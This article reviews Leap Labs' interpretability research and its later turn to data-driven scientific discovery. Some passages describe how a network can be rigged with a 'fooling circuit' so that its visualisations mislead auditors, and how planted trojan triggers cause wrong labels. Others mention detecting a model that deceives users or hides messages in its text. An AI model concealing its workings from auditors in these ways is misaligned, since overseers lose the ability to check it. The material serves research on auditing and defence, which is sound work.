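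Another reader doubted the scientific aim and knew of hardly any useful knowledge that had come from interpreting neural networks. Rumbelow replied that a trained network could be used to see patterns in data, and that the company would do this only with narrow systems. She linked to two papers, in the journals Cancers and Scientific Reports, and to a DeepMind project in which mathematicians looked at which inputs a trained network relied on and used this to find and prove a new theorem about knots. The reader was not worried about narrow systems themselves but thought the methods might still carry some risk, and concluded that the two mostly agreed. The examples show that knowledge can be gained this way, but three cases are too few to show how often it works.

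### How Prototype Generation works

*Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) described Leap Labs' method for making prototypes. Ordinary feature visualisation only tries to maximise a chosen output or internal activation (a number the network computes on the way to its output), and the resulting image may affect the network very differently from any photograph. A prototype must also keep the network's internal activations close to those that natural images produce.

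The paper gives this condition in two forms. Let Ā(l) be the average activations in layer l for natural images of a class, A(l, P) the activations for the prototype, and A(l, I) those for one natural image. The first form is

Σ |Ā(l) − A(l, P)| ≤ Σ |Ā(l) − A(l, I)|, with the sums running over all layers.

This measure, the L1 distance, adds up the differences, so the prototype should be closer to the class average than a real photo is. The second form uses Spearman similarity, which ignores the size of the activations and compares only their rank order. It equals 1 when the order is identical:

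SS(Ā(l), A(l, P)) ≥ SS(Ā(l), A(l, I)) for every layer l and every natural image I in the class.

The method itself works like this:

1. Start from random pixels and adjust them until the network gives every class roughly the same probability. The search then starts from a neutral image.
2. Randomly resize, rotate and shift the image before passing it to the network. Adversarial noise often depends on exact pixel positions, so this makes it less useful to the search.
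3. Calculate the loss, the number that the search tries to reduce. It combines the class loss, which is the negative of the target class's logit, with a high-frequency loss that penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels.
4. Use the gradient to change the pixels directly, and repeat for 512 steps.

Tagade and Rumbelow compared this with Lucent, a public implementation of an earlier method by Olah and colleagues. Lucent builds the image from a mixture of waves instead of adjusting each pixel, and has no high-frequency loss. The comparison used ResNet-18, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. These are the average Spearman similarities to natural images for the three classes they illustrated:

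| Class | Prototype Generation | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito net | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Flute | 0.54 | 0.31 |

The paper attributes the earlier method's low scores to the mixture of waves. That may be right, but the two methods differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

### The case against feature visualisation

Tagade and Rumbelow were responding to *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a critique first circulated in 2023. It showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. The researchers added a "fooling circuit" of six units to the image network InceptionV1, including a switch unit that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. When the network processes photographs, the circuit's output unit responds to feathers as before.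 During feature visualisation, the switch connects the output unit to a unit for donuts, and the resulting picture shows a donut. Doing this for every class at once reduced the network's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

Most developers don't sabotage their own models, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered network. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photos of cats. In the first two-thirds of InceptionV1, the activations for a visualisation differed from those for photos of its class about as much as the activations for photos of unrelated things did.

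The critique also includes a mathematical proof of the limits of feature visualisation, which finds only where a function peaks and so reveals little about the rest of it. For any method of predicting a network's behaviour from its visualisations, there is a network on which the method's worst error is at least as large as that from always guessing the midpoint between the network's lowest and highest outputs.

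Tagade and Rumbelow chose 11 ImageNet classes at random, took 100 photos of each, and compared prototypes and individual photos with the average activations for the class.

| Measure | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers where prototypes were closer than photos (L1 distance) | 55 of 67 | 150 of 223 |
| Layers that met the Spearman condition | 38 of 67 | 147 of 224 |
| Mean Spearman similarity: prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
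| Mean Spearman similarity: photos of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean Spearman similarity: photos of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On average, prototypes did well on the kind of check that the earlier visualisations had failed, but they didn't fully meet the paper's own definition, which requires the Spearman condition to hold in every layer. Their advantage over real photos is less surprising than it sounds, because each photo's background and pose pull it away from the class average, while a prototype can combine the features that most photos share.

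The authors had also used Spearman similarity to design the method. They tried 125 combinations of resizing, rotation and shifting, and kept the one whose goldfish prototype was most similar to goldfish photos in ResNet-18. Goldfish was not one of the 11 test classes, and the results on InceptionV1 were about as good, so this tuning probably doesn't explain the whole result. But passing a check is weaker evidence when the method was tuned to pass it, and Geirhos and colleagues had warned that even without such tuning, passing would not prove a method trustworthy.

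Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledged that they had not dealt with fooling circuits. Their method also starts from random pixels, so a switch could probably learn to recognise its images. They responded to the proof by arguing that test sets offer no guarantee either, since two models can get identical scores and still differ on the next input. They therefore presented prototypes as a supplement to test scores. I think that reasoning holds for developers debugging their own models.

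In an audit, however, a company might want to hide something from a regulator. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisation is not a reliable tool for outside auditors, which is a serious problem for Leap Labs' hope of supplying audit methods.

### What a prototype revealed

The paper's best practical evidence is a prediction about graduation photos. ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" included a prominent face, while its prototype for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, had a much fainter one. Before they had any test photos, Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that the network would tend to mistake a mortarboard for a gown when a face was also visible. On photos that contained no gowns, the network recognised 92.3% of mortarboards without a face but only 70.5% of those with one, and the average probability it gave to "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. It had learned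 a spurious correlation between faces and gowns.

The face in the gown prototype was also light-skinned, so they predicted that the network would do worse on darker-skinned people in gowns. Its accuracy was 60% for darker-skinned people and 72.5% for lighter-skinned people. With about 50 photos in each group, a gap of this size could easily be chance, although the researchers found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented in the training photos. Both predictions came true, but two cases can't show how often prototypes would mislead a developer.

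### A competition with known answers

A competition at SaTML 2024, a machine learning conference, addressed the lack of ground truth by using an image network with trojans, which are faults planted so that a particular trigger causes a wrong output. The organisers knew the triggers, so they could tell whether an interpretation was correct. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and Tagade and Rumbelow are among its co-authors.

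Four of the trojans were secret. A spoon in the picture could make the network label the picture "lawn mower", a carrot "drum", a chair "coho salmon" and a potted plant "punching bag". Tagade and Rumbelow identified the first three with Prototype Generation but mistook the potted plant for a Christmas tree. Two rival entries, from Nicolson and from Yun and colleagues, found all four. Of the other two entries, one found three of the trojans and one found only the spoon.

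Tagade and Rumbelow had to change their method for the competition because pushing a logit as high as possible tended to bring out the strongest natural features of a class and hide subtler features such as a trojan. They replaced that goal with one based on cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. They also rewarded variety among prototypes of the same class. Natural features still tended to dominate, and Tagade and Rumbelow doubted the method would be practical for finding trojans at scale.

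Both entries that found all four trojans compared the faulty network with a normal one. Nicolson's method, for example, looked for concepts that affected the faulty network more than the normal one. Prototype Generation, as described in its paper, used only the suspect network. This is harder but more realistic, since an auditor will rarely have a clean copy to compare against.

Casper and colleagues thought Prototype Generation might be particularly good at showing uncommon features, because it assumes very little about what an image should look like. "Prototype Generation" acknowledges that stronger assumptions could make the pictures easier to recognise, but avoids them because they can also add plausible details that the model never learned.

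Rumbelow still held this view in comments she had posted by mid-2026. She wrote that there was still no real ground truth for models of any reasonable size, and that good tests are usually causal, meaning that a researcher changes something inside the model and checks whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. She was also wary of methods that find only what researchers already have in mind. A detector for "harmfulness" trained on the kinds of harm they can think of may work well on those but miss others that the model also represents. By then she was working on Exemplar Partitioning, a method for studying which of a model's internal activations lie near each other. She described her first causal tests of it as interesting but "by no means conclusive".

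### Explaining the output of language models

In August 2024, Leap Labs' *Why did ChatGPT say that* introduced PIZZA, free software that estimates how much each part of a prompt contributed to a language model's output. PIZZA removes or replaces parts of the prompt and measures how much the probability or meaning of the output changes. This avoids relying on the model's own explanation of its answer, which might not give the real cause. For long prompts, PIZZA can save time by using the large-chunks-first method from Rumbelow's pathology research.

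PIZZA is model-agnostic in Rumbelow's original sense. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it can be used on closed models such as GPT-4, though it has to split the prompt with GPT-2's tokenizer as a stand-in, which may hide some details.

The post's example is a puzzle that GPT-3.5 got wrong. Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", John enters the room, and the model has to say in one word what John thinks is in the box. Leap Labs attributed the error to the instruction to answer in one word, parts of which scored up to 0.31, compared with about 0.09 for each part of the label. Changing the instruction led to a better answer, which is some causal evidence for the explanation. However, "apple" scored 0.36, higher than anything in the instruction, so the scores alone did not show that the instruction caused the error.

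The team hoped that unusual patterns in these scores might reveal when a model was making things up, deceiving its user or hiding messages in its text. It suggested these uses as future research and reported no results. The same post described Leap Labs as a company that uses interpretability "to accelerate scientific discovery from data", which the launch post had called a side quest.

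## The turn to scientific discovery (2024 to 2026)

Leap Labs repeated the new description of the company on a recruitment page that was online by September 2024. In July 2025 it published accounts of the Discovery Engine, a product built for scientific discovery. A user supplies a scientific dataset, and the system trains models on it and reports the patterns the models have learned.

Leap Labs gave its reasons for turning to science in a startup contest entry for The AI Conference, online by September 2025. It argued that scientists test only the hypotheses they think of, so most of what their data could show goes unnoticed. The company had 11 collaborations under way and planned to sell first to agricultural biology and materials science. It did not explain there what had happened to its plan to get AI labs to use its safety tools. According to *Automating Scientific Discovery*, Summify's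 automatic summary of an interview with Rumbelow, the idea goes back to a network from her pathology work that could identify immune cells in a way human pathologists couldn't follow.

### Why look in the data

Rumbelow made the argument at greater length in May 2025, in a write-up of her talk for longevity researchers. Most AI tools for science start from published papers, and many published results don't replicate. Some tools build knowledge graphs, which link facts extracted from papers to suggest, for instance, that a known drug might treat another disease. She put the typical extraction error rate at about 10%. If each link is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all four links in a chain are right only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. Even perfect extraction would copy any false claims in the papers.

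Rumbelow's own example supports these tools more than she allowed. BenevolentAI used a knowledge graph to identify baricitinib, an existing drug, as a possible COVID treatment, and the drug did reduce deaths. She objected that only six of the graph's 378 candidates strongly inhibited the target protein. But the others were not necessarily errors, because a drug that inhibits the protein weakly is still an inhibitor.

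Her alternative, as in the launch post, was training a network directly on measurements and extracting the patterns it learned. Those patterns may combine variables that nobody thought to test together, whereas a language model can't repeat a finding that nobody has written down. She preferred to train each model from scratch so that its patterns came only from the dataset. She acknowledged that this approach depends entirely on the quality of the data, and sometimes on having a lot of it.

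One reader replied that the approach assumes that the interpretation describes the model accurately and that the model describes the process that produced the data. The reader doubted both assumptions and suggested tests, including adding fake variables that could not have caused anything and running the method on synthetic data with a known answer. Rumbelow had proposed much the same kind of test for interpretability methods while at MATS.

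Another reader, from ecology, was shocked to learn that the company's collaborators used to spend months looking through such data in Excel, since statistical software and simple machine learning had been common in ecology for a decade. *The Discovery Engine* (2025), the company's white paper, claims that the system is hundreds of times faster than manual analysis, but a laboratory with a good statistician would see a smaller gain.

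### How the Discovery Engine works

Two 2025 papers describe the system: Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine*, and a plant study by Faizi, Mehta and colleagues, *Growth Cost and Transport Efficiency Tradeoffs Define Root System Optimization*. It has four stages:

1. **Prepare the data.** The program fills in missing values, removes duplicates and turns categories into numbers.
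2. **Train models.** It tries many kinds, from linear regression and decision trees to neural networks, and keeps the one that predicts best on data held back from training.
3. **Extract patterns.** It measures which variables matter most, generates prototypes (here, invented rows of data that push a prediction as high or low as possible), and looks for the smallest changes that would switch a prediction.
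4. **Check and rank.** It tests the patterns against the original dataset, uses a language model to compare them with the scientific literature, and writes a report that ranks them by novelty.

The third stage is where Leap Labs' earlier research ended up, with rows of a table in place of photographs. A pattern, in the company's sense, is a set of conditions C on a few variables under which the outcome y behaves differently, for example because

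mean(y | C) ≠ mean(y).

The company calls a pattern a "discovery" if the existing data support it and a "hypothesis" if the model is extrapolating beyond them.

In a hepatitis C dataset, for example, the system picked out two liver enzymes measured in blood tests, AST and ALP. People with ALP between 50 and 66 units per litre were less likely than average to be infected. But among people whose AST was in the top 20%, the same ALP range was associated with a sharply higher risk. A list that ranks variables one at a time would not show this, because the risk associated with an ALP level depends on AST.

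### Manganese and the shape of roots

The plant study is the best-documented case. Faizi and colleagues, mostly at the Salk Institute in California and French research institutes, studied how *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, balances two aims. Short routes from the root tips to the stem make transport efficient, but a root system with less total length costs less to grow. The best compromises minimise

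α × (total length) + (1 − α) × (travel distance),

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 every root tip has its own straight line to the stem. At α = 1 the network uses as little root as possible. The researchers traced photographs of real roots and calculated which α each root system came closest to.

They had about 180,000 measurements from more than 10,000 plants, covering several mutants and many levels of nutrients. Averaging similar plants reduced these to about 12,000 rows. They first tested the Discovery Engine on total root length, which biologists already understand well. It recovered known effects, such as longer roots after a move to low nitrogen, but was inaccurate for the youngest and oldest plants, for which there was little data.

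The system linked α to the plant's age, to a double mutant called hy5/chl1-5, and to manganese. α was especially low in plants that spent five days without manganese and then moved to a high level. The biologists went back to the measurements and found that α fell as manganese rose, meaning that plants with more manganese grew more root in exchange for shorter routes. No other nutrient they tested had this effect.

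The researchers then tested a possible mechanism using two mutants, each lacking a protein that carries manganese. If the mechanism were right, the mutants' roots should have had a different α from those of normal plants, but neither mutant's did. Manganese in the surroundings may still affect α, but the first explanation for the effect failed.

People outside Leap Labs have therefore confirmed the pattern only to a limited extent. The biologists who designed the experiments checked the result, but mainly in the dataset the system had learned from, and four of the paper's authors came from Leap Labs. A proper replication would need another group to grow new plants, and none seems to have reported one. The French research archive HAL still listed the study as a preprint in May 2026.

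The company's contest entry goes further than the preprint, describing a new combination of genotype and nutrients that "dramatically improves root structures". Faizi and colleagues report the mutant and manganese as separate influences, and a lower α indicates a different compromise rather than a better root.

The entry also claims strong evidence "disproving a foundational assumption" in meteorology. According to Summify's summary, the assumption is surface layer theory, which describes the air near the ground, and it failed in 20% of coastal samples. Exceptions on that scale could matter for offshore wind farms, but they would show the theory's limits more than disprove it. The summary also mentions new markers for identifying immune cells that react to tumours.

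### What the benchmark measured

Foxabbott and colleagues, all at Leap Labs, compared the system's predictions with those of five published studies: Fan and colleagues on hepatitis C, Zhang and colleagues on concrete, Todorova and colleagues on climate beliefs, Betancourt and colleagues on ozone, and Mi and Sun on hearing loss. Where a study predicted several outcomes, the table gives the average.

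| Dataset | Measure | Original study | Discovery Engine | Best model in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | accuracy | 0.915 | 0.977 | decision trees |
| Concrete strength | error (lower is better) | 3.26 | 0.28 | neural network |
| Climate beliefs (4 outcomes) | R² | 0.468 | 0.485 | decision trees |
| Ozone (15 outcomes) | R² | 0.535 | 0.653 | neural networks |
| Hearing loss | accuracy | 0.891 | 0.893 | decision trees |

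R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. The ozone result is the most convincing, with better scores on 14 of 15 outcomes. The climate result is closer to even, with the system doing better on two outcomes and slightly worse on two. One of the original climate scores in the average was also a classification accuracy, not an R². For hearing loss, the gain would amount to about six people even if the test had included all 2,814 participants. The original study did better on AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk (0.947 against 0.895).

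The tenfold reduction in error on the concrete dataset needs checking because it would be extraordinary for such heavily studied data. The original error was in megapascals, but the paper gives no unit for its own error. The system rescales data automatically, so if it calculated the error on rescaled values, the two numbers aren't comparable.

None of these scores measures whether the patterns are new or true. The paper gives example patterns for each dataset, and most of them agree with earlier research. For example, concrete with little blast furnace slag and a lot of aggregate is weaker, and warm places with high levels of a nitrogen oxide have more ozone. This agreement is reassuring, but it means those patterns were already known. The hepatitis pattern is the most likely to be new, but the paper reports no test of it on other patients.

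Checking patterns against the original data catches those that exist only in the model, but not those that exist in the sample by chance. If a program tests 1,000 worthless patterns at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will pass. One of Rumbelow's readers asked how the company allowed for this, and the benchmark paper doesn't mention correcting for it.

A pattern that holds up in new data may still not be causal. Hepatitis C damages the liver and so raises AST, which makes AST a good predictor of infection, but a drug that lowered AST would not remove the virus. In the hearing data, people who got more vitamin E had less hearing loss, perhaps because of the vitamin or because they were healthier in other ways. A model can predict well without distinguishing these cases. The manganese result is better evidence of causation because the researchers set the manganese levels themselves.

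Work reported in 2026 also weakened the contrast Rumbelow draws between language models, which she doubts, and data-driven methods. *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) describes how Robin, a system of language-model agents from the non-profit FutureHouse, proposed treating a common cause of blindness with a glaucoma drug. The drug then increased a useful clean-up process in retinal cells 1.89-fold. A commentary in Nature noted that such ideas mostly recombine published facts, as Rumbelow would expect. But one of Robin's agents also analysed raw laboratory data, and human analysts confirmed its conclusions.

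### Continued work on language models

Leap Labs kept studying language models after it turned to science. After releasing PIZZA, the tool for tracing an output back to parts of the prompt, Rumbelow explained in more detail how much computation it needs. Removing one token at a time from a 1,000-token prompt takes about 1,000 runs of the model. The method that starts with large chunks needs only a fraction of that if few tokens matter, but could take 4,000 runs or more in the worst case. She invited others to benchmark it. She also noticed that the scores for the visible prompt fell when a hidden system prompt was responsible for the output, though she wondered whether there was another explanation.

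She also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with many other researchers, including some from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. The paper, a survey of research on models' internal workings, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. Rumbelow's own later work brought together two of its problems: how to find features inside a model without labelled examples, and how to tell whether those features are any good.

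Her proposal was Exemplar Partitioning, which she introduced in a 2026 LessWrong post, *An Introduction to Exemplar Partitioning*, and a paper first released that May, Rumbelow (2026), *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a fixed number of directions dᵢ and rebuilds each activation a from a few of them. In its basic form it minimises

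‖a − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

where fᵢ is the amount of each direction. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few directions. Rumbelow argued that this bundles together two commitments that make sense for taking activations apart and rebuilding them, but that may be unnecessary for finding out what a model represents.

Exemplar Partitioning drops both:

1. Subtract a typical activation from each activation and scale the result to length 1.
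2. Compare it with the exemplars, which are real activations saved earlier. If the nearest is within a set distance, add the new activation to that exemplar's region. Otherwise, make it a new exemplar.
3. Stop when a whole batch of activations produces no new exemplar.

The only important setting is the distance, which determines how fine the map is. Exemplars stay fixed because moving averages drifted towards the centre of the space and absorbed most of the data. Each exemplar comes with the text that produced it, so researchers can match regions between different models.

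Rumbelow tested the method on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts in which a detector must separate texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The post reported a score of 0.881, below the best sparse autoencoder result, but a revised version of the paper raised the method's score to 0.937.

| Method | Use of labelled examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
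| Linear probe | trains on them | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, region averages | picks one region per concept | 0.937 |
| Word counts | trains on them | 0.931 |
| Best sparse autoencoder result | picks one feature per concept | 0.911 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, exemplars (same dictionary) | picks one region per concept | 0.832 |

An advantage of the dictionary is that building it took about a thousandth as much data as training the sparse autoencoder. The score is less impressive than it looks because a classifier that only counts words does almost as well, so the benchmark can't show much about deeper structure. The best result also used the average of each region rather than the real activation that gives the method its name.

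A more demanding test used 21 models that other researchers had trained to give clues about a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow looked for regions that appeared in a trained model but not in the original, and listed the vocabulary tokens closest to each. In 17 models, the secret word was among the four closest tokens for at least one region, and in two more the closest tokens were related to it. The method failed on "rock" and "salt". Rumbelow chose the regions without using the secret word, but she knew it when she judged the results. An auditor would have to pick the right word from the lists without knowing it. She also found that changing activations according to these maps could alter whether a model refused harmful requests, which is causal evidence that some regions affect a model's behavior.

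The method has limits. A region groups activations by whatever dominates them, so a finer map might split "red" into French and English uses without isolating language as a separate feature. The regions also depend on the order in which the data arrive, which seems to conflict with Leap Labs' 2023 rule that methods should give consistent results from any random start. Rumbelow's answer was a score that predicts which regions are likely to be unstable, so researchers can set them aside.

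Leap Labs remained small. Its job advertisement *Senior ML Researcher*, online in March 2026, describes a venture-funded team of eight. Another of its recruitment pages, from early that year, describes the Discovery Engine as fully automated, from raw tables to finished report. According to the interview summary, academics who publish their data could use a free web version, and the company was starting paid work with industry. Rumbelow was still publishing from Leap Labs in September 2026, when her revised paper named both AI safety and scientific discovery as uses for finding features in models.
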